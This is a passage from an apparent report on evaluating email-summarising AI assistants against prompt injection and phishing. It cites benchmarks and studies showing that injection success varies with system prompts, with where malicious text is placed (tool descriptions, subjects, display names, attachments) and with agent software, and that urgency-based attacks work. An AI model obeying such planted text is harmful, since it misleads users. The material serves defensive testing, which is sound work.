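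The test should include honest mail, because an assistant can avoid every fraud by being useless. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites an extreme example from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark than AgentDojo. CaMeL, the design that fixes an agent's plan in advance, let no attack succeed but also completed none of the users' tasks, so it would have ranked first if only successful attacks were counted. CaMeL needs detailed rules for each set of tasks, so this result doesn't mean that it can never work on AgentDyn.

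A summary completes its task when the reader gets the right information quickly. Testers could ask readers when the oak will arrive or how much Pellow's invoice is for, and time their answers. This would also expose an assistant that copied out the whole email, which would keep every cue but save the reader no time.

### Ordinary instructions and the whole product

Testers should give the assistant the same instructions that customers' assistants have. Models behaved differently depending on their instructions in Kanaan and colleagues' test of a credibility question, in Meller's description of a security instruction, and in Litvak's comparison of system prompts. If a tester adds "watch out for phishing", the results may therefore not show how customers' assistants behave.

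A prompt can also make an agent look safe by accident. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under AgentDojo's default prompt, but the model had often put off financial tasks because the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act. That is reasonable for studying whether a model follows planted instructions, but a test that estimates the risk in a real product should use that product's own prompt, even if it makes the assistant hesitant.

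The people reading the summaries shouldn't be on guard for fraud, unlike the Nebulon participants, who had been given a phishing lesson. Testers could also use Zheng and Becker's cover story about trying out email interfaces, as long as they explain the real purpose afterwards.

Finally, a model's score can change a great deal with the software around it. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to compare 13 models. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool is for. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 9% of the time when the text was in the output and 75% when it was in the description, while for GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 55% to 7%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was.

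An email sender can't normally edit a tool's description, so these rates don't apply to inboxes. But a sender can put text in the display name, the subject, the body or an attachment, and a test that covers only the body may miss weaknesses in the other places.

AgentBait provides more direct evidence, because all five agent programs used the same model, GPT-4o. Attacks that used urgency succeeded 83% of the time against Browser Use and 43% against Skyvern-AI. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that difference. For an inbox assistant, the whole product includes the spam filter, the software that prepares the prompt, the model, any checks on its answer and the screen that Ruth sees.

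Testing the model separately still helps find the cause of a failure. Suppose the product's summary of Ruth's email leaves out the sender's address. The tester can give the same model the same instructions and the email with its full headers. If the summary now includes the address, the mail software probably wasn't passing it to the model, and the developer should fix that before paying for a better model.
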